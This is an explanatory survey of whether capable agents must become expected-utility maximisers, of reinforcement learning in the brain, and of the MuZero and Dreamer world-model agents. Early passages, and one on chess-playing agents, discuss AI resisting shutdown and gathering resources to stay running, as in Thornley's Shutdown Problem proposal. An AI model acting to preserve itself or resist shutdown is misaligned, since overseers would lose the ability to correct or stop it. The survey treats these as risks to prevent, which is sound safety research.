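This agent can face a money pump too. It can keep A or swap it for B. If it takes B, it can then keep B or swap it for A-minus. Neither swap goes against its preferences, so it might make both and lose a dollar. But it can avoid the loss by following a rule that Thornley recommends, which is never to choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it will refuse A-minus and keep B.

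This rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the rule forbids B because the agent turned down something better, and the only other option is C, which is worse than B. Then both B and C are worse than what the agent turned down, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken the better option in the first place.

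Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proposes using such gaps to make AI systems safer, by training agents to have incomplete preferences. An agent that prefers a long run to a short one has a reason to resist shutdown, and one that prefers a short run has a reason to seek it. Exact indifference would avoid both problems, but a slight improvement to either run would make the agent prefer that run, whereas a gap can survive such improvements. The proposal will fail if capable agents inevitably complete their preferences.

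### Does the rule work?

Some commenters on Thornley's post objected mainly to its title, because they would call von Neumann and Morgenstern's result a coherence theorem. Thornley doesn't mind how people use the term. He argues that no theorem supports step 1 as people usually state it.

Yudkowsky replied that the important question is whether an agent avoids dominated strategies, rather than whether it can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. He asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future and avoids dominated strategies but can't be described as following probabilities and utilities. Without one, he suggested, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which can't lose anything because it has no preferences.

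Thornley answered that a rock is a poor comparison, since we can represent it as indifferent between all options. His own example is an agent as powerful as you like, with the preferences described above for A, A-minus and B. This example refutes step 1, but it is abstract. Another commenter gave a more practical one, a system trained to recognise unfamiliar situations and stick to a default option in them.

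The original rule was too broad. Suppose an agent turns down a safe option for a gamble that looks better, and then loses. Under the original rule, it would have to refuse a slightly worse version of the safe option, even if that version is much better than what it now has. Thornley agreed that the rule should apply only when the agent has learned nothing new since it turned the option down.

The agent also has to remember which options it has turned down, and this gradually restricts its choices. Once it has given up B for A, it has to act as if it prefers A to a slightly worse version of B. Thornley accepts that after a wide enough variety of decisions, the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, although this might take a very long time or never happen.

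Thornley made a larger concession when he came to doubt that we should assume foresight in predicting how real AI systems will behave. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. If it knows what offers are coming, it will simply choose A. If it doesn't, it may choose C over A, pay 1p to swap C for B, and pay another 1p to swap B for A, ending up with A and 2p less than it could have had. So money pumps may give us some reason to expect transitive preferences after all.

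With foresight, this agent will pay 1p to take A at the start, because it knows that taking C would lead it to A at a cost of 2p. If no further offers were coming, it might have taken C. The agent is therefore spending money to avoid being in a position to trade. Thornley is inclined to call this irrational, but it isn't a dominated strategy.

### Agents made of subagents

In 2019, John Wentworth argued that an agent with incomplete preferences is like a committee whose members can each veto a change. He thought such a committee could avoid exploitation without maximising a utility function. He later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and Lorell argue that the committee misses gains it could get by completing its preferences.

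In their example, John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David accept a swap of pizza topping only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. These vetoes can leave them with mushroom when they could have had pepperoni, which they both prefer.

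Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a contract. Suppose John and David expect 30 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 60 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John gives up his veto, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average, 30 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 30 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and 30 mushroom pizzas in effect become pepperoni. Each expects to gain 30 units of utility.

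The same trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare either with a third, as with Thornley's A, A-minus and B. Wentworth and Lorell also show that if there is no such trio, a utility function fits the agent's preferences. They conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to commit to more complete ones or modify themselves to have them.

They present this as an informal argument and point out several weaknesses. It assumes that John and David expect the same offers. It also assumes that they ignore the future when trading but consider it when signing the contract. This could happen if a designer or a training process set the preferences of a short-sighted agent in advance.

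Thornley answers that the missed gains come from the short-sighted veto rule, and that an agent with the same gaps in its preferences can follow a better one. Sami Petersen supports this with proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen's agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps. It rejects any plan that is worse than another available plan and chooses freely among the rest.

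Suppose this agent has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can swap it for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni. Keeping the mushroom is worse than ending up with pepperoni, so the agent won't keep it. It may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. It gets the benefit of the contract without filling any gap in its preferences. Petersen proves that agents of this kind neither accept sure losses nor miss sure gains, even when they are uncertain about what will happen.

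Petersen also considers whether such an agent will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. A hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. If it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred the hay, because it could equally well have chosen the water.

The mule knows about both options from the start. For agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, Petersen proves that no gaps in their preferences get filled if no new options appear. If new options do appear, there is a permanent limit on how far the preferences can be completed, so some gaps always remain. These proofs don't cover cases where the agent is unaware of some possibilities and chance events also play a part.

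Petersen's result removes the incentive that Wentworth and Lorell describe, at least for agents that plan this way, but it doesn't show that training will produce such agents. One commenter on Thornley's post argued that maximisers may be a simple and natural kind of agent, so developers who build the most powerful agent they can will probably get something close to one. Thornley replied that this could well be right. He mainly disputes the idea that if someone does build a powerful agent of another kind, money pumps will turn it into a maximiser.

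### How much of the argument survives

Bales also rejects the argument, but focuses on different weaknesses. He suspects the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is only to model an AI system's behaviour. He thinks continuity is the clearest gap in the argument, because nobody has found a money pump for it.

An agent that violates continuity might pay 1p to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some terrible outcome, and the same 1p to avoid a 1 per cent chance, a 0.1 per cent chance, and so on without limit. This looks odd, but each penny buys a lower risk, so there is no guaranteed loss. Bales thinks a capable AI might behave this way, for example if it considers the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad. He suggests we could drop continuity and use a more general model, or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

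His objections to step 2 matter more for predictions about real systems. Successful organisations can have preferences that go in circles. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol make up a company's board and decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards still decide by majority vote even though companies face strong competition. Presumably the circles rarely do much harm, or voting has benefits that make up for the harm. There is also some evidence that many animals satisfy the axioms better than humans do, perhaps because more complex preferences are harder to keep consistent.

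Consistency also brings fewer benefits than the fruit trader example suggests. An agent loses nothing to a money pump unless someone knows about its preferences, can supply the goods and wants to exploit it. (Bad luck can occasionally produce the same sequence of choices, but this creates pressure to change only the preferences it affects.) Even an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can fall victim to fraud, threats or someone who understands the stock market better.

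Making an agent's preferences consistent takes effort that developers could instead spend on teaching it about finance. Exact maximisation also requires too much computation if the agent has a detailed picture of the world, although the agent may be able to approximate it. And an agent may not want a more consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a successor without this cycle might prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A. The original agent would consider this worse than wasting the money, because it prefers C to A.

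Bales concludes that the drawbacks of perfect consistency probably outweigh the benefits. He still thinks pressure to avoid exploitation is likely to push advanced AI closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations it often encounters or where others are likely to exploit it.

This weaker claim, which is close to Grace's, is the version of the argument that holds up. For example, we can expect a system that trades all day against skilled opponents to drop any circular preferences about prices. But we can infer little about how it will choose between two options that it rarely faces and that nobody has an interest in exploiting. We also can't infer that a system with gaps in its preferences will fill them, since it can avoid losses by planning ahead or by remembering what it has turned down.

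The pressure also has little effect on what the agent wants. An agent that values every chess game it wins, with no limit on time, place or number, may have reason to gather resources and stay in operation. One that only wants to win today's game has much less reason to, though its preferences can be just as consistent. Bales therefore thinks that a convincing version of the argument would have to start with evidence about which utility functions AI systems are likely to have, such as evidence from how current systems are trained. He suggests that knowing this much about an agent's goals may be more useful than the expected-utility model itself.

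## The human brain as an agent that mixes habit, planning and a world model

Humans are still the only agents known to manage their own work, relationships and plans over decades. People who expect powerful AI to be a system of learned parts cite the brain as their main evidence, because it seems to combine habit, planning and a world model. Support for this view of the brain comes largely from experiments on how animals and people learn from reward.

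### The temporal-difference error and dopamine

In temporal-difference learning, the method from the corridor example, the size of each correction depends on the temporal-difference error, δ:

δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(current)

new V(current) = V(current) + α × δ

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, V is the estimated value of a situation and α is the learning rate. The error is positive when things turn out better than the estimate and negative when they turn out worse.

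Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits a moment and then gets juice worth 10. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the monkey currently estimates the value of the light at 2 and the value of the wait at 6. When the wait begins, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, so the value of the light rises to 3.7. When the juice arrives, the error is 10 + 0 − 6 = 4, so the value of the wait rises to 8.

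After many trials, the wait has a value of 10 and the light a value of 9. The juice produces no error because the monkey expects it. But the monkey can't predict when the light will come on. If its estimate just before the light is 0, the light produces an error of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is −10.

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded this pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice instead of at the juice. When the predicted juice didn't come, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due. These neurons release dopamine in several parts of the brain, including the striatum, a deep structure that helps to select actions. In the standard account, dopamine works like the critic's signal in an actor-critic system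 and makes an action more likely if a positive error follows it.

Neuroscientists disagree about how well the formula describes dopamine. Based on measurements in mice, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine release better fits a method in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its cause. The standard account also doesn't specify how V is estimated. It could be a record of past rewards, as in a habit, or the result of consulting a world model.

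### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game to distinguish these possibilities. Seventeen people played about 200 rounds each. In each round, they first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30 per cent of the time. Each second screen offered two more options, each with some chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly, so the players had to keep learning.

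Suppose symbol A usually leads to a pink screen and symbol B to a blue one. A player picks A, lands on blue by chance, chooses an option there and wins. A player who works purely by habit will be more likely to pick A again, because A came before a win. A player who plans will be more likely to pick B, because B is the better way to get back to blue. The two strategies agree after a common transition and disagree after a rare one:

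| Previous round | Habit | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat the first choice | Repeat the first choice |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

The players showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that ran both strategies and averaged their estimates, the median player gave habit a weight of 61 per cent and planning 39 per cent. Individuals varied a lot, with a clear effect of reward in 14 of the 17 players and a clear sign of planning in 10.

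The players were in a brain scanner, which allowed a second test. If the striatum belonged to a separate habit system, its error signal should not have reflected the 70/30 structure of the game, even in people whose choices did. Instead, the signal reflected estimates from both habit and planning, and it reflected planning more strongly in people who planned more. This counts against the idea of two completely separate systems that compete for control. However, the scanner measures oxygen in the blood, so it can't show directly what the dopamine neurons were doing.

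### Muddled players or real habits?

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, challenged the finding that people mix habit and planning. They had set out to study habits, as they explain in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, but their players behaved in ways that neither habit nor planning could explain. They concluded that the players had misunderstood the game, so they replaced the abstract symbols and percentages with a story that gave a physical cause for each event. In one version, the players were musicians who travelled by magic carpet to perform for genies. With these instructions, the players planned almost all the time and showed little or no sign of habit.

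Hare and Feher da Silva also showed in simulations that a planner with a wrong model of the game can look like a mixture of habit and planning. For instance, a player who wrongly suspects that symbol A brings luck will pick it again after a win, whichever screen it led to. This player is using a model, but the standard analysis counts the choice as evidence of habit.

But another team repeated the magic-carpet experiment with 59 people, compared with 24 in the original, and again found a mixture of habit and planning. Leaving out the people who had failed a question about the rules made no meaningful difference. Keeping each option in a fixed place on the screen, so that choosing it always needed the same hand movement, strengthened the sign of habit on one measure but not on another.

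Instructions clearly matter, since Castro Rodrigues et al. (2022) also found that explaining the structure of such a task made people plan much more. The stakes matter too. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* shows in simulations that a player who plans earns no more in the original game than one who acts from habit. A calculation suggests why. Suppose the best option on the pink screen wins 60 per cent of the time and the best on the blue screen wins 50 per cent. Choosing the symbol that usually leads to pink then wins 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57 per cent of the time, and choosing the other wins 53 per cent. Few people would notice a difference of four percentage points or think hard to gain it.

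The 61 per cent figure therefore applies to one game, not to the brain in general. More recent work studies what shifts the balance between habit and planning. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn which strategy their environment calls for, and found that its demands do guide them. *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence* links the growth of habit in teenagers to changes in the dopamine system.

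The brain may also use methods other than habit and planning. Momennejad (2017) tested one called the successor representation. For each situation, the brain stores a prediction of which others usually follow, and it separately records what each situation is worth. A rat using this method might store that the left door usually leads, several rooms later, to cheese. If cheese loses its value, the rat can avoid the left door at once. But if someone moves a wall halfway along the route, the rat will keep expecting cheese until it has walked the new route. In two experiments, people likewise adjusted more easily to changes in rewards than to changes in the order of events. A learned system can evidently get some of the flexibility of planning without searching through possible futures each time.

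### Millidge: reward attached to concepts

Experiments with levers and symbols don't explain why people care about justice or good manners. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has also studied neuroscience, proposes an explanation in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023). He calls it speculative and expects many details to be wrong.

In Millidge's account, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns a world model by predicting sensory input. Its language areas learn in much the same way as a language model. The basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum, learn habits through model-free reinforcement learning. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, learns through reward how to use the world model. Millidge compares it to a controller that learns which prompts to give a language model so that the model can work through a long sum step by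 step.

The brain learns to plan, and it plans slowly. A person mostly uses the world model to picture a desired outcome and acts on that picture, rather than simulating many futures step by step. Even chess experts rely heavily on recognising patterns, although chess rewards calculation.

The basal ganglia receive the world model's summary of a situation rather than raw sights and sounds, so reward can become attached to any concept in the world model, including abstract ones. For example, a child hears adults call some acts fair and others unfair, and learns to predict these judgements. "Fair" becomes a distinct concept, close to others that the child already likes, and praise and blame then attach reward to it. Eventually the thought of acting fairly can be rewarding in itself. The cortex can send such signals back to the areas that produce dopamine, and so partly shapes the rewards that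 train it.

Millidge thinks learned concepts matter most when basic needs are met. A starving person has a strong and frequent reward to pursue, while a comfortable person gets few such rewards and falls back on asking "what should I do?", which the world model answers with ideas learned from the surrounding culture.

In this account, concepts that often occur together also end up close together in the world model, so liking one makes a person like the other. Millidge uses this to explain why people's views on logically unrelated political questions are correlated, and why propaganda works through repetition alone. Values also exist in several forms, as concepts, as the rewards attached to those concepts, and as habits of thought. Each can change without the others, so someone can stop believing in an ideology and still judge people by its rules for years.

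### Byrnes: innate drives as the reward function

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, puts more weight on what evolution built in. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. It learns from scratch, so its outputs are useless early in life. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits come from the genome. It runs reflexes such as shivering and vomiting, and sends the Learning Subsystem the rewards that train it.

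Byrnes calls the sources of these rewards innate drives. A squirrel and a human have broadly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts while a human's rewards gaining status.

Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. If the cortex learns from scratch, the genome can't connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because it can't specify in advance which neurons there will come to represent dark shapes. Byrnes argues that this is why the Steering Subsystem has its own simpler system for processing sight, and others for taste and smell.

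*Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished* describes the brain as having much in common with an actor-critic system that uses a world model and a value function with many dimensions. According to *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, each dimension is a prediction of how a plan will affect the body. When someone considers a plan, several brain areas predict, for example, whether it will lead to food, tension or laughter. Experience trains each prediction, and the hypothalamus and brainstem combine them into one judgement of how desirable the plan is.

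Suppose a person's trip to the kitchen scores 8 for food and 3 for effort. When the person is hungry, food counts in full and the trip is worth 8 − 3 = 5. After a large meal, food counts for nothing and the trip is worth −3. The person can change their mind without first going to the kitchen and being disappointed. Byrnes gives the example of rats that had learned to avoid a lever associated with unpleasantly salty water. When experimenters deprived them of salt for the first time, the rats went straight to the lever.

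The resulting desires can be inconsistent. When a reward is larger or smaller than predicted, the brain has to guess which of the person's current thoughts was responsible. It uses rough rules to guess, so the same plan can seem attractive when the person thinks about it one way and unattractive when they think about it another way.

Counts of cell types give some support to the two-part division. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases of the mouse brain, which classify neurons by which genes are active in them. The atlases show the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, where researchers once expected up to 1,000 types, repeats a smaller set many times, as do the striatum and cerebellum. This is what we would expect if the cortex runs a few general learning algorithms on a large scale and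 the deep regions hold hundreds of special-purpose circuits. But the paper has not been peer reviewed, and the evidence is indirect, since a region with few cell types could still have a good deal of innate knowledge in its connections.

### Where the two accounts differ

Millidge and Byrnes disagree partly over what "model-based" means. Millidge calls the basal ganglia model-free because they don't simulate the future. Byrnes calls the whole brain model-based because its value function evaluates the contents of a world model. Both descriptions fit a system that learns values for the concepts in a world model and can also plan with it.

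Millidge and Byrnes mainly disagree about where human values come from. Millidge thinks Byrnes studies the wrong circuits. He thinks the values people would want an AI to have are mostly concepts that each person absorbs from their culture. Byrnes traces compassion, guilt and the sense of fairness to social instincts in the Steering Subsystem. If Byrnes is right, a well-fed person still gets a steady supply of innate reward from friendship and status, so culture has less room to shape their values than Millidge suggests.

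There is evidence that both culture and innate drives shape human values. People with nearly the same innate drives hold very different values in different societies, and sometimes change them after reading a book. But Byrnes observes that high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social instincts although they understand the world well. They know which acts other people call wrong but aren't much moved by it, which suggests that learning a culture's concepts isn't enough to make someone care about them. This evidence is partly anecdotal, but it is a serious problem for a purely cultural account. Most plausibly, innate drives supply the motivation and culture largely determines which concepts it attaches to.

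The two accounts lead to different expectations about AI. Millidge expects a system trained on human writing to pick up human concepts of value, and hopes that developers can attach reward to them more consistently than happens in a human childhood. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to lack human motivations unless someone works out how to build them in.

### From the brain to AI

The human brain shows that a generally capable agent can run on a learned world model, reward learning and slow planning. Developers may still build powerful AI differently, because they don't face all the constraints that evolution did.

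Millidge estimates that a signal crossing the brain passes through at most about 50 layers of neurons, so a long calculation requires many slow repetitions. Most people couldn't plan by comparing every possible sequence of ten lever presses, but an ordinary computer could compare them in a fraction of a second. People may therefore rely on habit partly because their brains compute slowly. An AI with abundant computing power could plan far more often, although its planning would still depend on how good its world model was.

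Nobody knows the brain's learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would differ from any known algorithm. Millidge suggests that the cortex uses predictive coding, in which neurons learn from the difference between their predicted and actual input, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that the brain uses the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Two systems can divide the work between a world model, an actor and a critic in the same way and still differ greatly in how much experience they need. We therefore can't infer from the brain's success whether current training methods will produce an equally general agent.

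Byrnes thinks some innate drives may be necessary for intelligence and others are not. Curiosity is probably necessary early in training, before a system knows enough to seek information for a purpose. The system may also need something that directs its attention to people and language, since a purely curious system could look for patterns in clouds forever. But he doesn't think it needs social instincts, and developers couldn't easily copy them. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) describes the difficulty as connecting innate circuits to learned concepts. A circuit that rewards helping a friend has to respond to the idea of a friend in trouble, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will hold that idea. An AI could therefore have a brain-like design and pursue something no human wants for its own sake, such as a higher balance in a company's bank account. This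 possibility is central to Byrnes's argument that brain-like AI would be dangerous by default.

The role of the body is less clear. Much of the brain's reward depends on the state of the body, which can also alter how people learn. In the two-step task, hunger improved choices based on past rewards but not planned ones, according to *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action*. An AI in a data centre has no body to supply such rewards. Byrnes expects that a brain-like AI would still need many reward signals per second to guide its thinking, but that reliable signals such as human feedback would be rare and expensive. Developers would have to find a substitute for the body's reward signals, and their choice could affect the system's goals.

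### What human inconsistency shows

Millidge argues that people are not utility maximisers. He observes that they often act against their stated values, don't know what they want from life, and change their values after a conversation. He thinks nothing in the brain stores a fixed utility function and protects it from new learning. His observations are informal, and a determined defender of expected utility could explain some of them by supposing that people want different things at different times.

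A puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 is harder to explain in that way. It has two choices:

- Option A gives $1 million for certain. Option B gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
- Option C gives an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Option D gives a 10 per cent chance of $5 million.

Many people prefer a certain $1m to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1m, a 10% chance of $5m and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5m to an 11% chance of $1m. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference means that U($1m) is greater than 0.89 × U($1m) + 0.10 × U($5m), so 0.11 × U($1m) is greater than 0.10 × U($5m). The second preference means the opposite. No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices, and together they violate the independence axiom. Counting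 the regret of losing a certain million as part of the outcome would restore consistency, but it would make the choices harder to predict.

People with such preferences have built companies, governments and space programmes. So the money-pump argument's conclusion that any agent of roughly human ability will satisfy the axioms must be false. This doesn't refute Bales's weaker version, since hardly anyone is ever offered Allais's choices and loses money through them.

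Some evidence from humans also suggests a trend towards consistency. Even Savage, who had his own axioms for rational choice, made the common choices when Allais put a version of the puzzle to him. He later decided that he had made a mistake and changed one of his choices. Millidge notes that many people want their plans to have more control over their habits, and that more intelligent people tend to rely more on explicit reasoning. He considers this circumstantial evidence that the human mixture might not survive in an agent that could reflect on itself and change. But he adds that explicit reasoning can lead people into errors that simpler rules avoid, and that it may not produce better results than those rules with the same amount of computation.

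## MuZero and Dreamer: agents that learn a world model and use it to choose actions

MuZero and Dreamer are AI agents that learn a world model from experience and use it to decide how to act. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed both and tested them mostly on games. Each agent combines a world model with a policy and a value function, as the brain seems to, but for these agents the designers have published what each part predicts and when the agent uses it. MuZero searches through imagined moves every time it acts, while Dreamer uses imagined experience only in training and then chooses actions with its trained policy, without searching.

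### How MuZero chooses a move

DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human, but its programmers gave it the rules. It used them to work out the position after each imagined move, which moves were legal and when the game was over. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with a model that the agent learns for itself. The model has three parts, all of them neural networks:

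- The representation network turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari video game, into a set of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value for it.

To choose a move, MuZero encodes the current situation and builds a tree of imagined futures from it. It does this in a series of simulations, 50 per move in Atari games and 800 in board games. Each simulation has three steps:

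1. MuZero follows promising actions through the tree until it reaches an action it hasn't yet tried at that point.
2. It runs the dynamics network once to imagine the result of that action, and the prediction network once to evaluate it.
3. It updates the average value of every action along the path, using the imagined rewards on the way and the estimated value of the last situation.

At each branch, the simulation follows the action with the highest score:

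score = average value + 1.25 × policy probability × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action)

(The full formula has another term, which makes little difference in searches of this size.) Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. The search has tried A eight times, with an average value of 0.5, and B once, with a value of 0.7. A scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 3/9 = 0.83, and B scores 0.7 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 3/2 = 1.08, so the next simulation follows B. If that simulation lowers B's average to 0.4, B's score falls to 0.66 and the search returns to A.

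After the last simulation, MuZero picks a move at random, with probabilities that depend on how often the search visited each one. It then makes the move, observes the result and begins a new search.

### How MuZero learns from its own search

MuZero stores the games it plays and trains on short stretches of them. It encodes a situation from one of these games, then runs the dynamics network five steps ahead using the actions it took in that game. At each step, training moves the predicted reward, value and policy closer to their targets. The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the rewards of the next few steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after them. The policy target is the share of visits that the search gave to each action.

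The correction trains the policy to favour the actions that search favours. Suppose the policy gives action A a probability of 0.8 and action B a probability of 0.2, but 35 of the 50 simulations follow B. The training target is then 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so the policy will come to favour B without any search. The next search starts from better suggestions and can produce an even better target.

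The hidden state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy, so it doesn't need to contain a picture of the board or screen. If clouds drift across the background of a game without affecting the score, the model can leave them out. This greatly reduces what the model has to learn, but it ties the model to one reward.

### How much the search helps

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of the human level after 20 billion frames of play. The best earlier agent, the model-free R2D2, scored 1,921 per cent. A version of MuZero that needs less play, because it searches old games again with the newest network, reached 731 per cent with 200 million frames. The best earlier model-free agent had reached 431 per cent with the same number of frames.

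Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the amount of search. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to 10 seconds of search per move, although it had trained with only about 0.1 seconds, and it did as well as AlphaZero with a perfect model. In Atari, more search helped only slightly, and the improvement stopped at around 100 simulations. They suggest that the learned model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. MuZero still played Atari well when it chose moves directly from its policy, without searching.

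Search made a bigger difference during training. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the search-based training with a standard model-free method, using a network of the same size. The agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. An agent that used only six simulations per move in training, too few to try all eight of the game's possible actions, still learned an effective policy. At least in Atari, then, search was most useful for training a policy that could later play well with little search.

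### DreamerV3: practice in imagined futures

Dreamer relies completely on such habits when it acts. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its third version, DreamerV3, which has a world model, an actor and a critic.

Dreamer's world model predicts much more than MuZero's. An encoder compresses each image into a short code, and a network with a memory predicts the next code from earlier ones and the agent's actions. The model also learns to reconstruct the image from the code, and to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. Reconstructing the image is a form of self-supervised learning.

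DreamerV3 trains its actor inside this model. It starts from a situation in its stored experience, and the actor chooses an action. The world model predicts the next code and the reward, the actor chooses again, and so on for 16 steps. The critic estimates the return after the last step. Actions that lead to a higher return than the critic expected become more likely, and a small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying alternatives.

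For example, suppose the actor imagines walking down a corridor for 16 steps without a reward, and the critic has learned that the room at the end is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.997, setting off down the corridor is worth 0.997^16 × 10 ≈ 9.5. The agent can therefore learn to take the corridor even though the reward lies beyond the 16 steps it imagines.

Experts usually have to adjust a reinforcement learning algorithm's settings for each new task, partly because rewards and observations vary greatly in size. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1 into 0.69 and 10,000 into 9.21. With this and similar techniques, the same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and simulated robots.

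DreamerV3 beat PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, in every group of tasks. It also beat MuZero overall on Atari with the same amount of play and far less computation, though results varied by game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that MuZero scored 879,375 points in Asterix and Dreamer scored 441,763, while in Private Eye MuZero scored 100 and Dreamer 26,432. When agents had only two hours of play per game, EfficientZero, which searches before it acts, got the best results, but differences in the set-up make that comparison uncertain.

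Hafner and colleagues also tested which training signals matter most to the world model. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the image reconstruction or the predictions of reward and value from shaping the model's codes. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction. At least in these environments, the agent could learn most of what it needed to know about its world from predicting images, and needed reward mainly to learn how to act.

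### Diamonds in Minecraft

The best-known test of DreamerV3 is getting a diamond in the video game Minecraft. To do this, a player has to collect or make a series of items, starting with a log and working up to an iron pickaxe. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. Earlier agents needed recordings of human play or a carefully graded series of practice tasks.

DreamerV3 had neither. Hafner and colleagues trained it ten times, and every run found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor. None of the other algorithms they trained found a diamond, although some got as far as the iron pickaxe. However, DreamerV3 was still unreliable at the end of training, when it found diamonds in only 0.4 per cent of episodes, according to the earlier version of the paper.

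They also made the game easier in several ways. Breaking a block normally requires holding down a mouse button for hundreds of steps. An untrained agent choosing at random among 25 actions would have less than a 1 in 10^550 chance of holding it down for 400 steps, so they made blocks break faster. They let the agent craft items with single commands. They also gave it a reward of 1 the first time in each episode that it got each of the 12 items leading up to and including the diamond.

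These intermediate rewards matter because DreamerV3 discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step. A reward 333 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its full value, and one 24,000 steps away, or 20 minutes of play, counts for less than one part in 10^31. A reward for the diamond alone would therefore have almost no effect on the agent's first actions. DreamerV3 probably cuts down its first tree because the log brings a reward and other rewards follow soon after, rather than for the sake of the diamond.

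### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings

DreamerV3 learns by making mistakes in the real environment, which could be dangerous if the agent controls a robot. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained its successor, Dreamer 4, entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three phases:

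1. The world model learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and actions.
2. The agent learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, and to predict when they would earn a reward.
3. The agent practised the tasks inside the world model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitated behaviour.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 hour-long games in which Dreamer 4 and three simpler agents obtained each item. None of the agents had practised in the real game.

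| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Imitation, starting from Google's Gemma 3 model | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4, with practice in the world model | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

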